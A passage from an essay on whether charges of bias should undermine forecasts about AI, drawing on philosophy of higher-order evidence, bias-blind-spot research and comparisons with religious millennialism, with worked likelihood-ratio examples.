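The philosopher John Pollock's account of defeaters helps explain why. A defeater is information that takes away a belief's justification. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes two of Pollock's types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence for the belief supports it. Suppose you believe that a wall is red because it looks red. If the person who painted it tells you that she used white paint, her testimony is a rebutting defeater. If you discover that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater, because the wall would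 look red even if it were white.

The two types should change your confidence by different amounts. If one wall in ten in the building is red, finding the lamp should return your confidence that this wall is red to 10%, where it was before you looked. The painter's word should lower it well below 10%. Learning that a forecaster is biased is usually like finding the lamp, so it should return your confidence in the forecast to its earlier level and no lower.

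### Irrelevant influences

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless explanation of a belief. He thinks his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause his belief, but it is also a good reason for it. An influence on a belief is suspicious only if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

Many influences on our beliefs have no bearing on whether those beliefs are true. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by their meaning alone, and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the world. Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although they knew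 the same arguments. Cohen had to admit that, in some sense, he accepted the distinction because he went to Oxford. An AI researcher might similarly suspect that she would have dismissed the risk of extinction if her first job had been at a different company.

Vavova argues that we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. If every irrelevant influence undermined a belief, we could keep hardly any, since upbringing and education affect nearly all of them. But some influences should make us doubt a belief, as when someone learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine.

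She illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you. You then learn by email that half the participants saw a video containing subliminal cues, which made them misread the data as strong support for a particular conclusion. The researchers won't say which half you were in.

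There is now about a 50% chance that you misread the data. The data may seem obviously convincing, but that doesn't show that you saw the ordinary video, because people who saw the cues would say the same. The researcher who ran the experiment can't prove that nobody has ever manipulated her either, but she has no evidence that anyone did. Vavova thinks that evidence of a likely error is a reason to change one's mind, but the mere possibility of error is not.

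A believer accused of bias needs a reason to trust their own judgement that is independent of both the disputed belief and the arguments for it. Cohen could not defend himself by repeating the arguments he learned at Oxford. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, so if there is a right answer, one of them was apparently leading its students to the wrong one, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. An employee of an AI company may have a better defence if she has seen test results that outsiders haven't, because her access to them is a reason to trust her judgement that doesn't depend on her already being right about AI.

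Vavova leaves open how much people should revise their beliefs and in which direction, because this depends on what influenced them. Benjamin Todd found that he had misread growth on logarithmic curves, which made his forecasts too slow, so he knew which way to correct them. Someone who learns only that films have influenced her view of AI may be unable to tell whether they made her too fearful or too hopeful.

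White suspects that these worries are really about disagreement. Cohen was troubled because intelligent people who knew his arguments had rejected his conclusion. According to Vavova, White also imagines a case in which Harvard had no graduate students, but Cohen knew what such students would have believed. Cohen should still worry, and White thinks the worry is still about disagreement, even though the people who would disagree don't exist.

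Vavova replies that an influence can be worrying even if nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, their agreement would not be reassuring. Her reply seems right, and it applies to any group of experts who chose their field because they already held its views. They may rarely meet anyone who disagrees, but the selection effect is still a reason for them to be cautious.

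Few real cases are as clear as the experiment with the video. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", where learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Much of what critics say about forecasters' motives probably describes gray cases. A safety researcher who realises that her salary depends on the danger being real doesn't have to abandon her estimate, but she would be wise to recheck her reasoning.

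### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Christensen calls this type of evidence higher-order, meaning that it is about how well someone has assessed the evidence. In one of his examples, a doctor diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment, and then a nurse tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep should make him less confident in the diagnosis until he has checked it again, even though it has nothing to do with what is wrong with the patient.

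In another example, a drug ruins people's ability to solve logic puzzles but leaves them feeling normal. It affects 80% of the people who take it, and they almost always get the answers wrong. A volunteer drinks a coffee and answers a practice question: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true? He is certain that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the coffee contained the drug. Only about one in five people in his position would have the right answer, so he should become much less confident.

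This is true even if the drug had no effect on him and he reasoned perfectly. He can't argue that he must be immune because his answer is plainly correct, since people whom the drug affects say the same thing with the same conviction. Christensen says he has to "bracket" his reasons, or set them aside to some extent, even though they are conclusive. Someone who discovers the lamp shining on the wall can still think it was reasonable to believe the wall was red until then, but the volunteer has to doubt whether he was ever entitled to his answer.

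The same higher-order evidence can also affect people differently. A friend who has the same puzzle and knows about the drug, but drank no coffee, has no reason to doubt the answer. Likewise, evidence that a forecaster is biased gives her a reason to distrust her own assessment of the arguments, but gives no such reason to a reader who has assessed the same arguments competently and doesn't share the bias.

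Unlike drugs and exhaustion, bias pushes people in a particular direction, so they can sometimes correct for it. A person who knows she is prone to a bias can also decide how she will interpret a result before she sees it. Christensen discusses a scientist who knows on Sunday what a certain result would mean but learns on Monday that someone has put a reasoning-distorting drug in his coffee. He might still be able to rely on his Sunday judgment if he could be certain what it was. A written note would help a forecaster in the same way, if she wasn't already biased when she wrote it.

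### Can such evidence defeat a sound belief?

Not everyone agrees that the volunteer should change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the problem with a pilot, Aisha, who wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her instruments and maps support the conclusion that she does to a degree of 99%, and she correctly works this out. She then realizes that at her altitude she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without any feeling of confusion. Pilots in these conditions get such calculations right only half the time.

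It would be reckless for Aisha to fly on over the Pacific without further checks, which suggests that she should no longer be confident. But her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and her instruments support the same answer as before.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that this conflict is very hard to resolve. One rule of good reasoning requires Aisha to believe what her evidence supports, while another requires her to suspend judgement when she has evidence that her reasoning is faulty. We could add an exception to the first rule for cases like hers, but she might then get evidence that she had misapplied the exception, which would require another exception. Ranking the rules by importance leads to the same difficulty, since she could also have evidence that she was applying the ranking badly.

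The remaining option is a single rule covering every possible situation. It would be too complicated for anyone to grasp, and it would have to apply even to people with evidence that they were misusing it. But if such evidence cannot override this rule, it is hard to explain why it could override the original one. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even if the person has what looks like strong evidence that it is not.

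This conclusion has the awkward consequence that Aisha could be confident she had enough fuel while also thinking that her evidence probably didn't support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Horowitz (2014): if Aisha made many such calculations and trusted every result, she could count each one as a success without any independent check, and eventually dismiss the idea that hypoxia had ever impaired her.

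Lasonen-Aarnio's arguments remain in dispute. Skipper's *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* challenges her claim that higher-order defeat leads to irresolvable conflicts. Conee's *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* examines two other problems she raises and argues that one of them depends on an assumption nobody could justify.

Lasonen-Aarnio's puzzle about Aisha matters less to people who rely on her than it does to her. Suppose a controller on the ground knows only that she has reported having enough fuel. If pilots at her altitude are right half the time, and err equally often in each direction, she would be as likely to send that report with too little fuel as with enough, so the controller should give it no weight. He can do this without distrusting his own reasoning, so the puzzle doesn't arise for him. A second controller who has the instrument readings can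 do the calculation himself and be 99% confident in the answer.

Most readers of AI forecasts resemble one of the two controllers. Those who know only an expert's conclusion have reason to doubt it if she is biased, just as they would doubt a reading from a faulty gauge. Readers who have the evidence and can assess it don't need to rely on her conclusion.

### What a biased expert's word is worth

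Likelihood ratios show how much difference this makes. Imagine a reader who gives a 10% chance that AI will take over all research at AI companies within three years. An expert then asserts that it will. The reader thinks there was an 80% chance that the expert would say this if it were true, and a 20% chance if it were false, which is a ratio of 4. The reader's starting odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are

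(1 ÷ 9) × 4 = 4 ÷ 9,

or a probability of about 31%.

Suppose a critic proves that the expert would have made the same claim whether or not it was true. The ratio becomes 1, the odds return to 1 to 9, and the probability returns to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because the original 10% didn't depend on the expert's word. The probability would fall below 10% only if the expert were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true.

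The reader might also look at one of the expert's arguments, such as a trend in published test scores. Suppose she checks the scores herself and judges that they are three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If she starts at 10%, this argument alone brings her to odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. The critic's discovery doesn't change this figure, because the scores would be the same whoever had pointed them out.

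The reader should multiply the two ratios only if the expert's word and the argument are independent pieces of evidence. In that case, the combined ratio is 4 × 3 = 12, which gives odds of 12 to 9 and a probability of 57%. If the expert believes the claim solely because of that argument, her word was evidence only that a good argument existed. Once the reader has the argument, she should use it in place of the expert's word, which gives a probability of 25%. This is lower than the 31% she reached by trusting the expert, because the argument turned out to be slightly weaker than the expert's word had suggested. If the expert also has unpublished results, her word may still add something.

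Christensen discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. If Alice believes something because of certain evidence, she shouldn't treat her own belief as further evidence for it. It then seems odd for her friend Ben, who has the same evidence, to count her belief as further evidence. Christensen answers that Alice's opinion gives Ben a check on his own reading of the evidence, which it can't do for Alice. Philosophy, et cetera (2009) explains the asymmetry in the same way, and notes that adding our own judgement to the evidence behind it would be double counting.

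An expert's agreement can be useful even to a reader who has checked the argument, because she may have made a mistake. A biased expert's agreement is a less useful check. A reader who finds every argument about ancient history convincing needs such a check most. He would be convinced whether or not an argument was sound, so the fact that he is convinced is no evidence that it is sound. It has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the word of an expert who would say the same thing regardless.

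Real experts are rarely that biased. Suppose the expert has some chance of making the claim regardless of the evidence, and is otherwise as reliable as before. The table shows how her assertion should then change the confidence of the reader who starts at 10%.

| Chance she would say it regardless | Chance she says it if true | Chance she says it if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
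|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 10% | 82% | 28% | 2.9 | 25% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

If the expert is only slightly biased, her assertion keeps most of its value as evidence. If there is a 50% chance that her motive determined what she said, her assertion still raises the reader's probability, but only by about four percentage points rather than 21. A critic who shows that an expert has a motive therefore also needs some idea of how likely it is that the motive determined what she said.

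The direction of the bias also matters. Suppose this expert, who has a 50% chance of making the claim regardless, denies it. She would do so only when the bias wasn't controlling her answer, so the chance of a denial is 10% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, the same 1/4 ratio as for an expert with no bias. Her testimony is weaker evidence only when she says what the bias favors. On this model, a safety researcher's testimony keeps its full weight when she calls a particular danger exaggerated, and so does an AI company engineer's when he calls his own work dangerous.

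Debunking a sceptic works in the same way but raises the probability. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 10%, and then an expert denies it. If she takes the expert to be unbiased and gives the denial a likelihood ratio of 1/4, her probability should fall to about 3%. If she then learns that the expert would have denied the claim whatever the evidence, it should return to 10%.

### How an advocate can mislead with sound arguments

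Checking an argument protects a reader from its author's bias only if the reader also knows how the author chose it. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will look for experts who support the lawyer's side. The juror may have reason to discount an expert's testimony even if the expert is impartial. An author can select arguments in the same way.

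Suppose ten independent considerations bear on a claim. Each has a two in three chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true, and a one in three chance if it is false, so a consideration in favour has a likelihood ratio of 2 and one against has a ratio of 1/2. An advocate presents three considerations in favour, and the reader checks them and finds no mistakes.

Taken at face value, the three together have a ratio of

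2 × 2 × 2 = 8,

which would raise the reader from 10% to 47%. This would be right if the advocate had picked three considerations without knowing which side they favoured.

But he may have looked through all ten, intending to present any three favourable ones he found. In that case, the reader learns only that at least three of the ten favour the claim. The chance of this is 99.7% if the claim is true and 70.1% if it is false, so the ratio is

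99.7% ÷ 70.1% ≈ 1.4.

The advocate could usually have found three good arguments for the claim even if it were false, so the reader should raise their probability for it from 10% to only about 14%.

The result is very different if he presented every favourable consideration he found. The other seven must then count against the claim, and the ratio is

2³ × (1/2)⁷ = 1/16.

The reader should now lower her estimate of the claim's probability from 10% to 0.7%. Although she has three sound arguments for the claim, knowing how the advocate chose them should leave her more doubtful than she was before she heard any.

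The arguments are the same each time. The advocate has told no lies, and the reader has checked what he presented without making a mistake. But Lewis's advice to work through the sum isn't sufficient when someone else has decided which numbers to include, so a bias can affect even readers who take nothing on trust.

Hearing from an equally biased opponent only partly corrects the problem. Suppose a sceptic looks through the same ten considerations and presents any three that count against the claim. The reader then learns that there are at least three on each side, which is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so she should return to 10%. This keeps her from mistakenly moving to 47%, but she still doesn't know which side has more support.

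She would learn far more if the sceptic searched carefully and found only two considerations against the claim. The other eight would then favour it, so the combined ratio for all ten would be 2⁸ × (1/2)² = 64, and her probability should rise to about 88%. What either advocate wanted would no longer matter, because she would know the direction of all ten.

In real debates, nobody knows how many considerations there are, and they vary in strength and overlap, so we can't apply these figures directly to forecasts of AI. But the problem they illustrate is common. A company could publish only the tests on which its system improved, and a critic could collect only the system's most foolish mistakes. Both collections might be accurate, but we would learn little from either about how capable the system was. An honest person who remembers supporting evidence more easily than opposing evidence will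 also present a one-sided selection, without intending to.

### When the charge succeeds

A charge of bias should greatly reduce our confidence in a claim only if three conditions hold. We must be relying on the biased person for the conclusion or for the choice of arguments. The bias must be strong enough that the person would probably have said much the same even if the claim were false. And we must have no independent way to check the claim.

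Ballantyne discusses an example of Christensen's that shows how much the details matter. At a high-school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, and you lose little by doing so because you heard both performances yourself. If you had arrived late and missed them, his remark would have been your only evidence, and learning who he was would have left you with almost none. Ballantyne adds that the father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism, in which case you would no longer have good reason to infer that he was biased.

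Forecasts meet these conditions to different degrees. Predictions of benchmark scores are the easiest to check. A forecaster's motives may affect how much we trust such a prediction today, but they won't matter once the results arrive. Readers who can examine the task data behind Naam's case for slower progress don't need to know what he hopes for, but they should ask whether other data would give a different result.

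Estimates of extinction risk are much harder to check. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% because he works at Anthropic is relying on his judgment. It is unclear whether his bias is strong enough to discredit the figure, since people in his position have motives both to overstate and to understate the risk. Until a critic can show that he would probably have given such a figure whatever the evidence, a reader who trusted him should move her estimate only partway back to what it was before she heard his.

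The same applies to a reader who accepts the superforecasters' median of 0.38% because of their record on short-range questions. If a critic showed that superforecasters give tiny probabilities to any unprecedented event, likely or not, she would lose most of her reason to trust their figure. She would again move back towards her earlier estimate, which might be higher or lower than Hubinger's.

Debunking arguments could therefore weaken estimates of catastrophe the most, because that is where readers rely most on other people's judgement. But a reader who rejects both figures is left with the probability she started with, and if that was only a feeling, someone could try to debunk it too.

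## Can those who charge others with bias escape the charge themselves?

Anyone who debunks a forecast is open to debunking too. Critics of AI forecasts also have a view of the future, even if it is only that nothing much will happen, and that view has causes too. Believers were pointing this out before the term "artificial intelligence" was coined.

### Explaining disbelief

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a human in conversation, and replied to objections from people who thought machines could never think. He called one objection "heads in the sand", the view that the consequences of machines thinking would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He thought people seldom said this openly but that it affected most people who considered the question. People like to believe that humans are superior to the rest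 of creation, and he expected intellectuals to feel this most strongly because they value thinking most. He suggested consolation rather than trying to refute the objection.

He also explained why people list things they think no machine will ever do. They have seen thousands of machines, each ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

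Neither explanation shows whether the sceptics were wrong. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a human so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Hardly anyone thinks a computer could do that by 2000, so people who doubted his date were right, including any who doubted it out of wounded pride. Turing himself answered the theological objection, that thinking requires an immortal soul, on its merits before he traced its popularity to the wish to feel superior.

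People who now say that sceptics about AI catastrophe are in denial are repeating Turing's charge. Yudkowsky gives a fuller version when asked why, if a risk of extinction is real, more people aren't doing something about it. He suggests that extinction is so unpleasant to think about that people search harder for arguments that it won't happen than for arguments that it will. He also mentions films in which somebody always saves the world. Ball points to fiction too, but as a cause of people's fear of AI.

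Yudkowsky's other answer comes from experiments on bystanders. Latané and Darley (1969) let smoke into a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three people were together, someone reported it 38% of the time. When one person sat with two of the experimenters' accomplices who ignored the smoke, that person reported it 10% of the time. This is partly because people look at others to judge whether there is an emergency while trying to appear calm themselves, so everyone sees other people looking calm.

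This weakens the sceptical argument that AI can't be very dangerous because most people aren't worried, since they might be just as calm if it were. But it gives no reason to think AI is dangerous. People who take their cues from one another could also spread alarm, and in an organisation where everyone expects a catastrophe, each person may be treating the others' fear as evidence.

### Four ways to show that an opponent is biased

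Ballantyne asks what would entitle us to call someone biased when they disagree with us and seem as well informed and capable as we are. He examines four strategies and finds each less useful than it looks.

The crudest form of the charge is dogmatic dismissal. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and learns that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it in 2050. He reasons that he is right, so the expert is wrong, and since the expert is not ignorant, stupid or careless, the cause must be bias. The expert could use the same reasoning against him. Anyone could use it against any opponent, even one who knew far more, so a person who accepted it would never have to change their mind because of a disagreement.

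A critic has a better case if the evidence leaves only one reasonable conclusion and the opponent rejects it. Ballantyne calls this unresponsiveness to compelling evidence, and takes an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever and have seen photographs of the Earth from space, so their belief needs an explanation such as bias. Someone would be in a similar position if they knew that AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026 and still insisted that it can't solve hard mathematics problems. So would someone who insisted that AI had already transformed the economy, when GDP and employment show no large effect. But people mostly argue about when AGI will arrive and how likely extinction is, and on those questions the evidence allows more than one reasonable view. The strategy also works only for critics who have already won the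 argument on the facts, and who therefore have little need to allege bias.

More often, critics point to something that tends to bias people, such as money, and note that it applies to their opponent. Ballantyne calls this attributing a biasing factor, and it is how we discount the opinion of Aksel's father at the music contest. The factor must tend to bias judgements of this type, it must apply to the opponent, and we must know of nothing that would counteract it. Suppose a critic uses this strategy against an engineer who predicts AGI in 2028 and owns shares in the AI company he works for.

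The critic could go wrong at every step. We have only rough theories about what makes people biased, and Kruger and Gilovich (1999) found that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are. We also tend to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. When a cyclist crashes, we may think him reckless, although he may have been late for an appointment. If the engineer confidently names a date, the critic may blame greed when a journalist had pressed him for an answer. And a critic who never looks for counteracting factors, such as an excellent forecasting record, won't know of any. Ballantyne therefore suggests that the critic must also have searched properly for such factors.

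This strategy can also backfire and debunk "our dissenters and ourselves", as Ballantyne puts it. If a stake in the outcome discredits an engineer, it also discredits a critic who has built a career on calling AI overhyped.

The remaining strategy is to exonerate oneself. Someone who uses it reasons that bias has led one side into error and that, since they aren't biased, it must be the other side. Ballantyne's example is the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who believes that he has more self-knowledge than a great many academics and is therefore more neutral. Fumerton admits that he risks sounding like "a bit of a jerk". A superforecaster who disagrees with an AI safety researcher might reason the same way, on the grounds that he has no job in the field and nothing to gain from either answer.

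Bias may not explain the disagreement at all. Both sides may have reasoned well from different assumptions, like the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study. Even if one side must be biased, the superforecaster needs a good reason to think that the biased side isn't his own.

### The pilot and the oxygen detector

Ballantyne compares people in this position to a pilot called Earhart who, like Aisha on her way to Hawaii, may be short of oxygen without feeling it. Repeating her fuel calculation would not help, because she would be using the same brain. She needs something that does not depend on her judgement, such as an oxygen detector.

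The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues studied the condition by shutting themselves in a steel chamber and pumping out air. In one test, two scientists planned to stay at very low pressure for an hour. People outside saw that they were blue, shaking and hardly able to stand, and let the air back in. In a barely legible note, one of the two complained that "some bastard has turned tap". Haldane wrote that he had always been confident during such experiments that he was sane, and realised only afterwards that he could not have been.

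A scored record of past forecasts can reveal a bias that a forecaster wouldn't find by introspection. Todd, for example, compared his predictions with results and found that he had underestimated AI progress. But such a record wouldn't reveal a bias that affected only someone's estimates of extinction.

Trying to correct one's own bias by thinking harder is less dependable. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first judgement, but Ballantyne notes that people who try this often end up more convinced that they were right. They may also remember how hard they tried to be fair and take the effort as proof that they succeeded.

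### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight biases to 24 Stanford students. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's. Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. Those students still rated themselves less susceptible, at 5.05 against 5.85, though the gap was smaller.

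The students did, however, think themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy. People can hardly overlook these, because they feel the fear and notice the missed deadlines. Similarly, a forecaster might admit that her last three predicted dates were wrong but see no sign that she wants the technology to arrive.

Even people who have just learned about a bias may not recognise it in themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that most people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% thought it would be less flattering than their own ratings, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought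 they were too modest. The 79 can't nearly all have been right, but some really were better than average, so we can't tell which students were wrong.

In another experiment, pairs of students took a test of social intelligence and received invented scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid. After reading about this tendency, students in those pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion more than their own (4.30 versus 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 7). Most of the difference came from students with high scores, who apparently suspected their partners of making excuses. If forecasters behave the same way, the side that recent events have favoured will be quicker to suspect the other of making excuses.

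Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, traced the blind spot partly to introspection. People look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, where it is rarely visible, but they judge other people more by their behaviour, and they think this difference is justified. According to Ballantyne, observers who read and heard detailed reports of other people's thoughts, and believed them, still considered those people more biased than themselves. A safety researcher may find only concern for humanity in her own thoughts but notice that an engineer owns shares. The engineer may likewise find only curiosity in his own thoughts but notice that her salary depends on there being a danger.

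Ballantyne also blames our habit of assuming that we see the world as it is. Someone who assumes this expects fair-minded people to agree with them, and suspects bias when they don't. Reeder and colleagues (2005) asked students about the American president's decision to invade Iraq. Students who disagreed with the decision attributed it more to self-interest than students who agreed with it did.

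Later work casts some doubt on what the blind spot means. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested three explanations for it in two experiments with 1,057 people, reported in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. The blind spot appeared for every bias they asked about, with an average gap of about half a point on a seven-point scale.

Mandel and colleagues rejected the explanation that people who claim to be less biased really are. Participants who did better on reasoning tests had slightly larger blind spots, but people who claimed to be unusually free of a bias generally showed as much of it as anyone else. Differences in how much participants relied on introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. Even when judging themselves, participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection.

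The researchers favour a third explanation, that the wording of the experiments produces much of the effect. Participants read a statement that people in general have a certain bias, and then rate the average person. It would be odd for them to contradict the statement, but they can't learn from it how biased they are themselves. As this explanation predicts, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings and were more often above the middle of the scale (74% compared with 50% in the first experiment).

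These results provide weaker support than they seem to. If people think others are more biased, for whatever reason, more of their ratings of others will be above the middle. Self-ratings should also vary more, because each participant is describing a different self but the same average person. The 2002 study provides better support because students rated a parent as no more biased than themselves. But they may have been as generous to their parents as to themselves, and the students who took the invented test saw more bias in a particular partner, not just in people in general.

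If the blind spot is mostly a product of wording, Ballantyne has one less reason to distrust people who exonerate themselves. But a superforecaster who feels impartial still needs some evidence that he is, because the feeling itself isn't evidence.

### Why opponents look biased

People may see their opponents as biased for logical reasons as well as psychological ones. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), argues that we are often rationally required to think that people who disagree with us are biased, even if we know nothing about how they reached their views. He treats a person's bias as a disposition to depart from an objective norm. To see how this could lead to his conclusion, suppose someone thinks the evidence supports a 10% chance of AI catastrophe and meets a critic who always argues for much lower figures. In her view, he keeps departing from what the evidence supports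 in the same direction, so she would be inconsistent if she kept her estimate and called him impartial.

This resembles dogmatic dismissal, but it is dogmatic only if she uses his bias to defend her estimate. That defense would be circular, because she inferred his bias from the estimate. If she comes to doubt her 10%, she should also doubt that he is biased. The critic can reason the same way about her. If Kelly is right, two reasonable people who disagree about AI may each be required to see bias in the other, so an onlooker learns very little from hearing that they do.

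### Should factual errors come first?

Yudkowsky would leave the psychology until last, because every uncomfortable truth will seem to match some psychological error. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a critic knows of 20 biases, each of which has a 25% chance of seeming to fit an idea that is false and a 15% chance of seeming to fit one that is true. If the biases are independent, the chance that at least one seems to fit is

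1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7% if the idea is false, and

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96.1% if it is true.

The likelihood ratio is only about 1.04, so finding a match is almost no evidence against the idea. A critic who named one bias in advance and then found that it fitted would have a ratio of 25 ÷ 15, or about 1.7.

Yudkowsky advises looking for factual errors first, and some charges of bias make this easier than others. To accuse someone of the conjunction fallacy, we would normally list the details that make their forecast improbable. With Todd's charge that people misread exponential growth, we know which calculation to check, but we have nothing to check when someone calls a believer wishful or a sceptic fearful.

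This is good advice for people who can find factual errors, but many readers can't tell whether a claim about an AI system is mistaken. Yudkowsky sees the same difficulty in physics, where he doubts that an expert on biases could check physicists' work without being able to read the equations. A reader who couldn't judge the facts and followed his rule strictly would have to trust a company's press release as much as an independent test until she knew enough to find a mistake in one of them. We don't follow this rule elsewhere. As Ballantyne points out, journal editors and heads of department may step aside from decisions because of possible bias, and nobody first has to prove that they would have decided wrongly.

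A reader can reasonably use evidence of bias to decide how far to trust someone, as long as she looks for it equally hard on both sides. Yudkowsky calls research on calibration "dangerous knowledge" because people are tempted to apply it only to their opponents. Someone who learns that experts are overconfident, and then discounts only the experts she disagrees with, will be harder to persuade than if she had never heard of the research.

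### Do the charges cancel out?

When each side can plausibly charge the other with bias, whether the charges cancel and can be ignored depends on how strong the biases are. The reader in the earlier example gives a 10% chance that AI will take over all research at AI companies within three years. One expert asserts that this will happen and another denies it. If neither is biased, the assertion has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the denial 1/4. The table shows what the reader should conclude if each expert had some chance of giving their answer regardless of the evidence, assuming that the experts judged independently.

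| Chance the believer would say it regardless | Chance the sceptic would deny it regardless | Combined likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.51 | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.95 | 18% |

If the two experts are equally biased, their biases cancel and her probability stays at 10%. It doesn't rise to 50%, because the unreliability of both experts doesn't make the claim as likely as not. If one expert is more biased, she should give the other more weight, and her probability could halve or almost double.

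To offset each other, the charges must also concern the same claim. Evidence that sceptics underestimate the pace of progress wouldn't offset evidence that believers exaggerate the danger, since both could be true. The charges aren't always equally well supported, as comparing Todd's evidence with Ball's shows. Neither side has shown that bias explains the other's estimate of extinction risk.

Where nobody can establish either charge, both sides should lose some confidence. Each knows that at least one of them is badly wrong, and may have no independent reason to think it is the other. Ballantyne concludes that we should hold some of our controversial beliefs less firmly. At the end of the eight-week study, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 20%. Suppose each allowed a 10% chance that the other had judged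 the evidence correctly and they had not. The sceptic's estimate would become

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%,

and the concerned participant's would become

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0.12% ≈ 18%.

Both estimates move by about two percentage points, but the sceptic's is now almost 18 times what it was, while the other has fallen by only a tenth. The sceptic could object that this method would let other people raise his estimate just by naming a large enough number. The objection is fair if he allows the 10% only because somebody disagrees with him. It is weaker if, on other subjects, he would trust people with the same knowledge and record, because he can judge that without first deciding who is right about AI.

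## In what ways do forecasts of transformative technology resemble religious belief?

Critics usually accuse a particular person or group of bias, but those who compare AI forecasts with religion accuse everyone who makes such forecasts. People have expected the end of the world, or the start of a perfect one, for thousands of years, and on this view AI forecasters have the same expectation, with a computer in place of God.

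In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) describes the dream that technology can repair a broken world, save the body from death and free the mind from matter. Religious prophecies of a new age usually start from the same discontent. Scholars call the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world millennialism, after the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation.

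### Apocalyptic AI

The religion scholar Robert Geraci has made the most detailed case that forecasts of transformative technology inherit ideas from Judaism and Christianity. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compares early apocalyptic writings with popular science books about robotics and AI, especially those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He finds in both a feeling of alienation from the world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope that people will receive purified bodies to live in it. Moravec and Kurzweil trust evolution, rather than God, to bring this about, and they expect people to leave their bodies by uploading their minds to computers.

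Geraci's comparison is stronger than a remark that someone sounds like a preacher, because all three elements appear in the same books. Almost any prediction of disaster has something in common with the Book of Revelation, but a match on all three is harder to attribute to chance.

Geraci argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that belief in transcendently intelligent computers and mind uploading results from pervasive Judaeo-Christian ideas about the apocalypse, and that other approaches to AI are common in Japan. The contrast with Japan is weak support for this explanation, because Japan has an apocalyptic tradition of its own. The thirteenth-century monk Nichiren founded one of the country's most successful schools of Buddhism on the idea that the world had entered a degenerate age. If millennial hopes arise in many cultures, Kurzweil could have arrived at his without borrowing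 them from Christianity.

The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil better than most people who forecast AI today. The AI Futures Project's milestones, for instance, concern when AI will be able to replace programmers and researchers, which could happen without anyone uploading a mind or wanting to. Even where the promises look similar, religious thinkers may not see the resemblance. Geraci and Robinson mention the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who argued that the hopes of posthuman advocates are mostly at odds with the promises of Christianity.

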